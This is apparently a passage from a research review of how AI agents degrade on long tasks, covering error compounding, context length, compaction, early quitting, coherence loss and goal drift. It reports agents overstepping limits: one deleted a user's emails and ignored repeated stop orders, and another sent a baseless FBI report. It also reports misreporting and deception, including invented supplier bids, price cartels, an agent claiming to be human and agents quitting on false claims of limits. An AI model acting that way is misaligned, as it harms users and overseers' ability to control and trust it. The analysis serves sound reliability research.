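Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows how difficult the classification is. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An auditor could count 81 bad steps, but these may have followed sensibly from one early mistake, since waiting makes sense for an agent whose record indicates that Turner has received the question. Alternatively, each report of waiting may have made the next one more likely. The record of a single run is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

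*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces more than 70 to 90 percent of errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's earlier replies. Some of those replies were wrong, and the model carried them into its final answer. Others were apparently correct but became misleading when new information arrived. Neither kind of error shows that the model became generally less accurate after making a mistake.

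The results in *When to Intervene?* (2026) give no sign that agents generally take longer to recover from later errors, as one might expect if mistakes eroded their abilities. The paper compared 613 pairs of errors, each pair from the same run. In 63.5 percent of the pairs, the agent needed no more steps to recover from the later error than from the earlier one, and the figure rose to 79.4 percent when both errors were of the same type. These figures include ties, so they are weak evidence that agents improve with practice. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed 60.0 percent of their tasks, compared with 20.6 percent for those that recovered from none and 18.0 percent for those that recovered from only some, though easier tasks probably account for part of the difference.

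Recovery also varies with the kind of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyzed 2,518 runs and found that agents recovered from their first mistake about 76 percent of the time in software engineering but only 16 to 18 percent of the time when operating a computer. Agents recovered about as often whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In the failed runs, the number of mistakes rose from the first third to the last, as self-conditioning would predict. However, the same rise would appear if agents failed to undo an early mistake and its consequences kept causing new ones.

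### Sixteen steps along a hidden chain

Shubhra Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* is a larger attempt to measure decline, with 10,664 runs by nine models. Six are open models, ranging from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3. The other three are GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which are small or old by the standards of 2026. In three of the four tasks, the model must track account balances, a changing variable or an edited text through a series of operations. In the fourth, it acts as an agent and follows a hidden chain, inspecting each item to learn where the next is.

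Success rates fell most steeply on the chain. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time when it had two steps. With 16 steps, four models never succeeded, and the best model succeeded a third of the time.

Mittal concludes both that success follows the compounding formula, p^N, and that the hazard rises during a run. These conclusions conflict, because the formula assumes constant accuracy per step. On the chain task, the stronger models' success rates did fall faster than a constant hazard predicts. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87 percent of the eight-step chains, so a constant hazard predicts about 76 percent for 16 steps, but it completed only 13 percent. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67 percent to 27 percent, compared with a predicted 45 percent. The individual figures are uncertain, since all of them are consistent with only 15 runs per model and length, and one small model did better at 16 steps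 than at four. Still, the large drop for Qwen2.5-72B is unlikely to be due to chance.

The faster drop may have causes other than earlier mistakes. Across the study's tasks, 21 percent of runs contained output that the software could not read as a valid action, and this happened more often in longer runs. Longer runs also had more text in their histories. Mittal did not insert errors into the history or remove them, so the study cannot separate the effects of these factors from self-conditioning.

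The fall in average accuracy from 58 to 44 percent between the first and last thirds of a run does not show that the hazard rises either, since a constant hazard can produce the same figures. For example, in a set of 15-step runs, 37 percent of the agents might be wrong from the first step, perhaps because the task is too difficult for them, while each of the others has a 2.7 percent chance per step of going wrong and never recovering. Average accuracy would then be 58 percent over the first five steps and 44 percent over the last five, even though the agents still on track are as reliable at the end as at the beginning.

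Mittal's projections to other benchmarks are not usable. They give a 42 percent success rate for eight-step tasks at an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2 percent.

### Documents that deteriorate from edit to edit

Errors can also build up when the model has no record of its earlier work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 language models edit real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Every edit had a counterpart that reversed it. For example, a model might split an organization's ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files back in date order. A model that made no mistakes would restore the original, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the final document with the original. Each sequence had ten of these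 round trips, for a total of 20 steps.

Each step ran in a new session, in which the model received the current documents and an instruction but nothing from earlier sessions. The only past mistakes in its input were those in the documents, so the setup tests almost purely for the accumulation of mistakes.

After 20 steps, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content, and the average for all 19 models was 50 percent. Results depended heavily on the field. Seventeen models handled Python code with almost no loss, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, kept at least 98 percent of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

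The damage slowed as the work went on. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 percentage points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the tenth. The loss also fell as a share of the remaining content, from 5.7 to 0.8 percent, so having less left to lose does not fully explain the slowdown. In a longer test of 100 steps, its score kept falling, to below 60 percent, but more and more slowly. One likely reason is that fragile documents break early, while sturdy ones such as Python files hardly change. A similar mixture of easy and hard cases makes the hazard appear to fall in METR's data. Another possible reason is that most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the edits repeated, and an edit may do less damage the second time.

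About 80 percent of the damage came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10 points, while many others left the document nearly intact. GPT 5.4 had such a failure in 14 percent of its sequences during the first round trip, and in 55 percent by the end of the tenth. If the risk had stayed at 14 percent per round trip, the share by the end of the tenth would have been 78 percent.

All four GPT models tested did worse when the researchers gave them a simple harness for reading and writing files and running code than when they wrote out the edited documents directly. The additional loss after 20 steps averaged six points, and for GPT 5.4 it was three. With tools, the models had to read two to five times as much text, and they rewrote files by hand more often than they edited them with a program. For GPT 5.4, the gap was already five points after the first round trip and never grew wider,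 so the tools made its edits worse from the start but didn't make the damage build up faster.

The study drew enough attention that the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe the benchmark as a stress test of work that nobody checks between steps, and say it does not measure overall ability, task completion or user satisfaction. They also caution that their simple harness does not represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools. For strong models, the note reports losses of 19 to 34 percent over 20 steps, but less than 1 percent for Python. The researchers' caveats are reasonable, but the note does not measure how much of the damage commercial products prevent.

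### Telling decline from accumulation

Even detailed records of an agent's steps can mix new mistakes with the effects of earlier ones. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. Once an agent made a mistake, they counted every later step that depended on it as wrong until the agent corrected the mistake or turned to something unrelated. This rule is meant to avoid giving an agent credit for work built on an error. But under it, the share of steps labeled correct would fall over the course of a run even if agents never became more likely to make a new mistake. The average share of correct steps can also make a weak agent look better than it is. The smallest model in the study completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up on difficult tasks before it could add many wrong ones.

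Results for whole tasks are even weaker evidence of what happens within a run. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested whether models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, can write code for working 3D simulations. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score for sequences of 13 stages was roughly a fifth of its score for short ones, although its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex program. Either a constant error rate compounding across stages or a real decline in accuracy could explain the drop.

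The planted-error experiment is the clearest evidence that mistakes make further mistakes more likely, but the effect appeared only in models that did not use the thinking mode. A model's partial recovery after researchers removed its earlier replies supports the same conclusion. In Serval's counting test, by contrast, the model carried one wrong number forward but kept counting accurately, and in Laban and colleagues' study, damage to the documents accumulated at a slowing rate. Accuracy may have declined in Mittal's chain task, since success fell faster than constant accuracy allows, but the cause is unknown, and the fall from 58 to 44 percent is not evidence of such a decline.

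## What happens as the context window fills

An agent can do worse late in a run even if it has made no mistakes, because the text it works from keeps growing. A model may reason less accurately from a long text than from a short one that contains the same facts. Once the text outgrows the context window, the harness has to remove some of it, possibly including something important. Some models also cut corners or stop when they appear to be running out of space.

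All three problems depend on how much text has built up. Chen and colleagues point out that this can vary independently of the task's length. An agent can complete a long task with a small window if its harness keeps summarizing, while a single question about a large archive can fill the window at once.

### Longer inputs with the same facts

Researchers gave a language model a problem in which x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46, and asked it for x3. The model solved this easily, but it failed when they inserted 25,000 spaces between the facts and the question. It correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three lines later it wrote that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

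In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested whether models do badly on long inputs only because they fail to find the relevant facts. They took short problems in arithmetic, math, general knowledge and programming, put the facts at the beginning and the question at the end, and filled the space between with unrelated essays. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted a recitation as correct only if it matched exactly.

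Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly from inputs of 30,000 tokens, the same number as from the short versions, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 percent. In the arithmetic task, which asks for the sum of three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy had fallen by more than half at 7,000 tokens, although it could still recite nearly all the lists.

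One likely reason is the way a model distributes its attention. To calculate the next token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose a problem takes up 300 tokens, and each filler token gets a hundredth of the weight of a problem token. With 30,000 tokens of filler, the problem receives half of the total weight, and with a million it receives about 3 percent. Real models do many such calculations in parallel, and some of them are far more selective, but as the text grows, more tokens still share the same total weight.

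Another likely reason is that models are trained mostly on texts much shorter than their context windows, so few training examples require them to connect a question with facts tens of thousands of tokens away.

Du and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate these explanations. In one, they masked the filler so that the model gave it no weight and worked from the same tokens as in the short version, only farther apart. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost about half its accuracy on the sums, roughly as much as when the filler was visible spaces. Unfamiliar distances can explain this loss, since the masked filler wasn't competing for weight. In the other experiment, they put the spaces before the facts, which kept the facts right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral-7B, another small model, even though the distance hadn't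 changed. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. However, the masked inputs were unlike anything the models would normally see, so that experiment may exaggerate the effect of distance in ordinary use.

Much of the loss was reversible. Mistral solved 35.5 percent of math problems when about 26,000 tokens of essays were added as filler. When it first recited the relevant facts and then worked from the recitation alone, it solved 66.7 percent, close to the 70.6 percent it solved without filler.

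Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 spaces in the input, GPT-4o still got every sum right and dropped only one point in general knowledge, though it lost seven points in math. Gemini 2.0 improved in math. These results fit the planted-error experiment, in which length alone did little harm to the largest models. But 30,000 tokens is a small fraction of the million that agents' context windows can now hold.

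### Long-context scores in 2026

Developers often report results for long inputs on tests like MRCR v2. In this test, a long conversation contains several very similar passages, typically eight, and the model must reproduce a particular one. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent at a million tokens, while Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 76 percent.

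The following table compares scores at shorter and longer lengths. R&D World took the Gemini figures from Google's model card, All Things How took the Claude figures from the Opus 4.7 system card, and Willison reported OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% at 128,000 tokens | 26.3% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% at 256,000 | 78.3% at 1 million |
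| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% at 1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million |

The developers ran these tests themselves and may have used different settings, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Every model did worse on the longer input, with losses ranging from less than four points for GPT-6 Astra to about 50 for Gemini 3 Pro. A newer model can also be worse at finding passages in a very long text while being better at shorter agent tasks. Opus 4.7 did far worse than its predecessor at both lengths, although its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from 80.8 to 87.6 percent.

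GPT-6 Astra's score shows that a model can now find nearly everything in a very long input, but not that it reasons as well from that input as from a short one. Llama could recite its problems perfectly and still fail to solve them. Scores tend to be lower on tests that require more than finding a passage. CodingFleet, a software vendor, lists GPT-5.5 at 74.0 percent on MRCR v2 at a million tokens but only 45.4 percent on a test that involves tracing connections through a large network described in the text, though the second task may be harder at any length. Measuring how much length hurts the newest models' reasoning would require repeating Du and colleagues' experiment on them, with the same problems at 1,000 and at a million tokens.

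### What compaction loses

When a run outgrows the context window, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in NOOA, an open-source harness from the chip maker NVIDIA. When the text fills 80 percent of the available space, the harness has a model summarize the history. It keeps the initial instructions and the ten most recent events word for word and replaces everything between them with the summary.

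An instruction can disappear in this process without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop has a 200,000-token window. At step 40, the developer writes, "Don't change the live customer database without asking me." The agent spends the next hundred steps reading code and running tests, and has no reason to touch the database. At step 150, the text reaches 160,000 tokens and the harness prompts the model to summarize it. The model writes 1,500 tokens about the likely cause of the double charges, the files it has changed and the tests that still fail. It leaves out the developer's message, which is about a dozen tokens long and hasn't affected the work so far.

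The harness now removes the old text. It keeps the developer's original request but deletes the warning, which came later. At step 170 the code is fixed, and the agent turns to the customers who paid twice. Correcting their records in the live database is a sensible next step given the text the model still has, which includes a goal, a diagnosis and a working database tool.

Something similar appears to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and, according to her posts, which Willison republished, told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Her screenshot shows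 it running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She told it three times in three minutes to stop, without success, then ran to the computer that hosted it.

The explanation rests on Yue's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which draws on a Business Insider article, also attributes the explanation to her and says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Yue asked the agent to check this inbox "too", so that instruction probably came after other requests, where even a harness that protects the initial instructions would not have preserved it. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new.

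Anthropic notes that compacted messages can be recovered only if the harness stores the original text elsewhere. NOOA archives the messages under labels, and Devoto and colleagues counted how often models reopened archived material when they could choose what to compact. GPT-6.1 Sol did so after at least 19 percent of its compactions, Kimi K3 after at least 7 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro after at least 3 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol also compacted the most heavily, typically shrinking its text to less than a third of its original size, so it had more to retrieve.

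An archive helps only if the model has some sign that it needs the missing text. An agent that remembers reading a figure can retrieve it, but an agent that has lost a prohibition won't know to look for it. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had this problem when it let Claude Sonnet 4.5 rely on notes the model wrote for itself. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and that performance fell because the model did not know what it was missing.

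How much compaction lowers accuracy depends on who chooses what to remove, and when. Devoto and colleagues had models answer 90 questions about US government finances by searching a large collection of documents, and limited the context they could use. With 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21 percent correctly when the harness compacted automatically, and 56 percent when the model could choose what to summarize and reopen the originals. It could evidently find many answers that it missed under automatic compaction. Kimi K3 improved only from 41 to 43 percent when given the same control. Doubling the context to 64,000 tokens helped it more, raising its score with automatic compaction to 52 percent.

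These experiments use a small window, which only approximates a much longer task. If a request still exceeded the limit, the harness deleted the oldest events and tried again, and this crude deletion may have caused some of the wrong answers. The advantage of letting models choose also shrank as the window grew. On a set of machine-learning projects, which probably needed less text, it appeared only in the smallest windows. A million-token window delays the first compaction, but a long enough run will still reach it and may then go through many more.

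### Finishing early when space seems short

In September 2025, Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarize its progress, take shortcuts and leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, even if it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety", though the name is not evidence that the model felt anxious. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. A warning at the start of the prompt did not stop it from wrapping up early, so Cognition's engineers added another at the end.

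Cognition then got better results by switching on a version of the model with a million-token window but never letting it use more than 200,000 tokens. With ample space apparently left, the model worked normally. The permitted amount of text was still 200,000 tokens and only the apparent limit had changed, so if the long text itself had caused the shortcuts, they should have continued. Cognition gave no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

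Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tried to measure the behavior with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, from 7 moves for three disks to 4,095 for twelve. They gave the puzzle to six models from 2025 and used a panel of other models to detect when one of the six claimed in its reasoning that the task exceeded its limits.

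Answers that gave up with such a claim made up 73 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66 percent of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11 percent of Sonnet 4.5's and 5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Across all six models, answers containing the claim were right about 15 percentage points less often than other answers from the same model on puzzles of the same size. When they were right, they were 54 percent longer.

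The low figure for Sonnet 4.5 does not contradict Cognition's account. Each puzzle was a single question, so the models were reacting to the length of the answer they had to write, not to a window that had filled over hours of work. The researchers say that every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, typically 60,000 to 128,000 tokens. The largest puzzles may have come close to those limits, since 4,095 moves at ten tokens each would take about 41,000 tokens before any reasoning.

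It is also unclear how much the claim contributes to the failure. A model may be more likely to complain about its limits on an attempt that is already going badly. Igbinedion and colleagues propose that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. Models that made the claim overestimated by 24 percent, while the others underestimated by 19 percent. But these estimates were collected after each answer, so the researchers don't know what the model had estimated when it gave up.

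The researchers also trained a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such claims. On seven-disk puzzles, it then made the claim 34 percent of the time, down from 63 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 3.3 to 6.7 percent, or one more puzzle out of 30. On five-disk puzzles, its accuracy rose from 76.7 to 83.3 percent. A model that gives up early may therefore be able to solve the problem, or it may be likely to fail even if it keeps trying.

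Anthropic's engineers saw the same early finishing in Sonnet 4.5 when they used it to build software over many hours. They reported that compaction was not enough to prevent it, so they had to restart the agent with an empty window. They no longer needed the restarts with Opus 4.5, the next model they tried. One of the company's engineering posts says that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behavior and another says that it was "gone", but neither gives a count.

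The behavior persists in later models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a developer guide to the company's 2026 model, warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarize and hand over, or cuts its own work short. This happens most often when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens, so the guide recommends hiding the countdown or adding a sentence saying there is plenty of space left. The guide also says that deep into a long session, the model sometimes announces its next action and then stops without taking it.

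In the most recent test, Devoto and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 64,000 tokens of space and a tool for compacting its own history. When the harness warned that space was running low, the model mostly acknowledged the warning, gave its answer and stopped. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted and kept working. Opus 5.5 really was close to its limit, unlike Sonnet 4.5 in Cognition's account, but it could have made more room by compacting. In small windows, it scored lower with the tool than with automatic compaction.

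Removing one sentence from the instructions reversed this. The sentence had told all the models to consider compacting only when 85 percent of the space was full. Without it, Opus 5.5 compacted regularly, and with 128,000 tokens available it typically started when only 16 percent was full. Kimi K3 started at 29 percent instead of 84. Compacting so early had no clear effect on Opus 5.5's accuracy, but with 128,000 tokens or more, it left Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight points below their scores with automatic compaction. Kimi K3's developers penalized it for overly long runs during training, and Devoto and colleagues suggest this may have taught it to save tokens even when it has plenty.

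## Loss of coherence in agents that run for days or months

An agent can lose coherence on a long task even if it makes few mistakes and has plenty of room in its context window. Chen and colleagues describe an agent as coherent when its actions stay consistent with a single picture of its goal and plan. This picture may change, so an agent that revises its plan because it has learned something is still coherent. It loses coherence when it forgets its commitments, contradicts itself or drifts into a different goal.

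If the agent repairing the online shop edits the wrong file, it has made a mistake that a failed test may be enough to correct. It has lost coherence if it concludes that the shop has gone out of business and spends the next two hundred steps writing farewell letters to customers, even if every letter is well written. This can happen when the context window fills up and pushes out the text that states the goal, but an agent can also lose coherence long before then.

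### A business that is easy to run for a day

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tests agents' coherence on work that is simple at every step but goes on for months of simulated time. An agent starts with $500 and operates one vending machine, which costs $2 a day. It looks up wholesalers, orders from them by email, sets the prices, and sends a second agent to restock the machine and collect the cash. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer.

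A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. At each step, the model receives at most the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep unlimited notes. Most runs took only five to ten hours of real time.

The same model could do very well in one run and fail completely in another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test, ended its five runs with an average of $2,218, but its worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. Only three of its runs made money, so those three must have averaged more than $3,300. OpenAI's o3-mini made money in four of its five runs but averaged only $907.

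For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task played for five hours and finished with $844. Backlund and Petersson expect people's results to vary much less than the models', partly because this person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. Backlund and Petersson could not measure this variation because they tested only one person.

### How a late delivery became a report to the FBI

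Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent had ordered stock and received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it treated the goods as delivered and told the second agent to load them into the machine. The goods were not due until later in the day, so the second agent reported an error.

The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later, but it searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an executive team that did not exist. It had also misread the rules, believing that it would fail after ten days without a sale, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the fee. It announced that the business was closing. When the next $2 fee was charged, it called it theft and addressed a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

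The harness kept reminding the agent to continue the mission. The agent replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with it. It later said the business's existence was "metaphysically impossible". By its own count, the agent still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

Most of the breakdowns that Backlund and Petersson describe began with the same misunderstanding about deliveries but developed differently. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences, which the harness could not execute. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had already arrived, and shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second. In a Gemini 2.0 Flash run, the agent declared the business a failure at message 245 but recovered more than 800 messages later, when it noticed the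 date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

In these runs, the agents made one ordinary mistake about the state of the world and then acted on it at length, much as the agent in the simulated software company kept waiting for a colleague who had never received its question. They were not in the habit of checking whether their original belief was true. The accumulation of small, independent errors therefore does not describe these runs well.

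### Breakdowns and the full context window

Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. For each model, they compared the average day it stopped selling with the average day its history reached 30,000 tokens, after which the harness dropped the oldest text.

| Model | Day sales stopped | Day history was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
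| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect positive correlation. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's figures are doubtful because its average and worst results are identical, which suggests that they come from a single run.

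The higher correlation doesn't prove that a full history causes breakdowns either. A model that uses few tokens per simulated day will fill its history later and also collapse later, whether or not one causes the other. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their history was full, as we would expect if forgetting were the cause, because the harness removes nothing before then. But Sonnet's business lasted another 51 days on average after its history was full.

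Individual runs are better evidence for Backlund and Petersson's conclusion. The run in which the agent tried to contact the FBI had gone wrong by message 190, probably well before its history was full, because the agent misread an email that was still in its history. Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with histories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. If forgetting were the main problem, the longest history should have helped, but the agents with more history did worse. That fits the finding that models reason less accurately from longer inputs, although each version had only five runs.

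### A simulated year with the models of 2026

The best current models no longer collapse in this kind of simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the business to a full year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives older scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2 and $5,478 for Gemini 3 on the same test.

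These scores are averages of five runs, so one collapse could be hidden among four good results, but the published ranges rule out a run that ended with nothing for each of the ten leading models. GPT-6 Astra's range, for example, is plus or minus $1,074. If one of its runs had ended with nothing, the range would have been at least $7,700 if it is a standard deviation, or $3,400 if it is a standard error. A run that earned well for eight months and then stalled would be harder to detect from these figures, but Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year with "no signs of performance degradation".

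Scores on the two versions of the test are not comparable, and some of the improvement may come from the harness. Andon Labs added better note-taking and a reminder system, which might have kept some of the 2025 runs from failing. It also clarified the scoring criteria. But GPT-6 Astra earned more than four times as much as GPT-5.2 on the newer test, so the models have improved too.

These results are still far below what the business could earn. The *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. This is an estimate of what is possible, not an actual person's score. An agent could stay coherent all year and still fall short of it by consistently negotiating badly or choosing the wrong products.

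A high score also does not mean that an agent behaved well. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Because Opus 5 was steadily pursuing its assigned goal, this misconduct is closer to an excess of coherence than a lack of it. A lower score can accompany better conduct. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and took part in fewer price cartels.

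### Stalling without collapse

Other recent tests have found agents that keep their businesses running but fail to learn from experience. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, homes, shops and offices. The machines share a warehouse, orders take three days to arrive, and every visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. Five models each ran this business three times, starting each run of 180 simulated days with 40,000 yuan.

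All 15 runs finished with more money than they started with, so none ended in ruin as runs in Vending-Bench had. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 yuan, beating a conventional stock-control program that followed fixed rules and earned 211,000. The other four models averaged between 92,000 and 148,000. Kimi K3's results varied most, with a standard deviation of nearly half its average.

In 13 of the 15 runs, the business grew more slowly between days 136 and 165 than between days 16 and 45. Shi and colleagues caution that this does not show that the agents' decisions got worse, because stock levels and outside conditions had also changed. Growth may also have slowed because the businesses found their easiest gains first.

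In one case described by Shi and colleagues, an agent based on GLM-5.3-Flash tried on day 163 to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units. It corrected the order, but on day 168 it made the same four requests and corrected them in the same way. In another case, a Kimi K3 agent bought the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. In the last purchase, it ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold during that period, although the warehouse already held 2,158. Both agents kept to their goals but failed to carry a lesson from one day to the next. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common such failures are.

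Even the strongest models can spend hours on something of little use. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, ran in the video game Minecraft. GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier system. But after an explosion destroyed the chest that held its best equipment and the bed that marked its starting point, it did almost nothing but grow potatoes for the next several hours.

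Vals AI wrote that the model "appeared defeated", which describes how the play looked to an observer. The agent had lost the results of its earlier work, so it needed food and had to do some rebuilding, but spending several hours on food suggests that it had stopped working toward the larger goal. This single run shows that such stalls still occur in a leading model, but not how often.

### Agents that run real shops

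Agents running real businesses face problems that a simulation may leave out, especially customers who try to manipulate them. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude-based agent called Claudius in charge of a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into steep discounts.

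Only the claim about the blazer is clearly a loss of coherence, because it contradicted the facts about the agent's situation in its instructions and history. The agent could have given the discounts on its first day. The same is true of the mistakes in a later trial at a newspaper's offices, where one agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. The supervising agent did not prevent this, perhaps because it was also a language model and could make the same kinds of mistakes.

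Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. Observer quotes Petersson as saying that the parts that fail are useful because they show how far away full automation is. In Stockholm, an agent based on Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running a café before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

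The AI Village, a public experiment that the nonprofit Sage began in 2025, gives agents from several companies a computer each and a shared chat, and sets them open-ended goals such as raising money for charity. Because the agents respond to one another, it is hard to tell whether an agent that goes off task became incoherent on its own or followed another agent's mistake.

These projects last for months, but they provide little evidence of how coherence changes over time. A shop can lose money because of poor location, high rent or bad luck, and people in these projects handle physical work and sometimes intervene. Nobody can rerun the same month with a different agent. Andon Labs has begun to address this by copying a real business into a simulation at a chosen moment, which ZenML calls a "digital clone", so that researchers can run several agents from the same point. Researchers could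 also use this method to test for decline directly, by comparing an agent that has months of history with one that starts from a short briefing, but no such comparison has appeared yet.

### Drifting to another goal

An agent can also stay busy and organized while its goal gradually changes. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this by giving agents an explicit goal and then exposing them to competing ones. They measured goal drift as the difference between an agent's behavior under these conditions and in a neutral baseline.

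The baseline is necessary because an agent may follow its goal imperfectly from the start. Suppose an agent manages a fund and has instructions to keep emissions low. With nothing to distract it, it puts 10 percent of the money into polluting companies. After many messages urging it to raise profits, it puts in 40 percent. The drift in this made-up case is 30 percentage points, because the first 10 were there before the messages.

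In one version of the test, the environment contains a competing goal. In another, the agent first pursues a different goal as a means to its main one, and the researchers observe whether it returns to the main goal. For example, the fund manager might have to earn a certain amount before it can afford to invest in cleaner companies. It has drifted if it keeps maximizing profit once it has the money.

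Every model drifted from its goal to some degree, though the amount varied widely between models. Drift was stronger when the agent had to adapt over long periods or was under pressure. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a supporting harness, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the most difficult setting.

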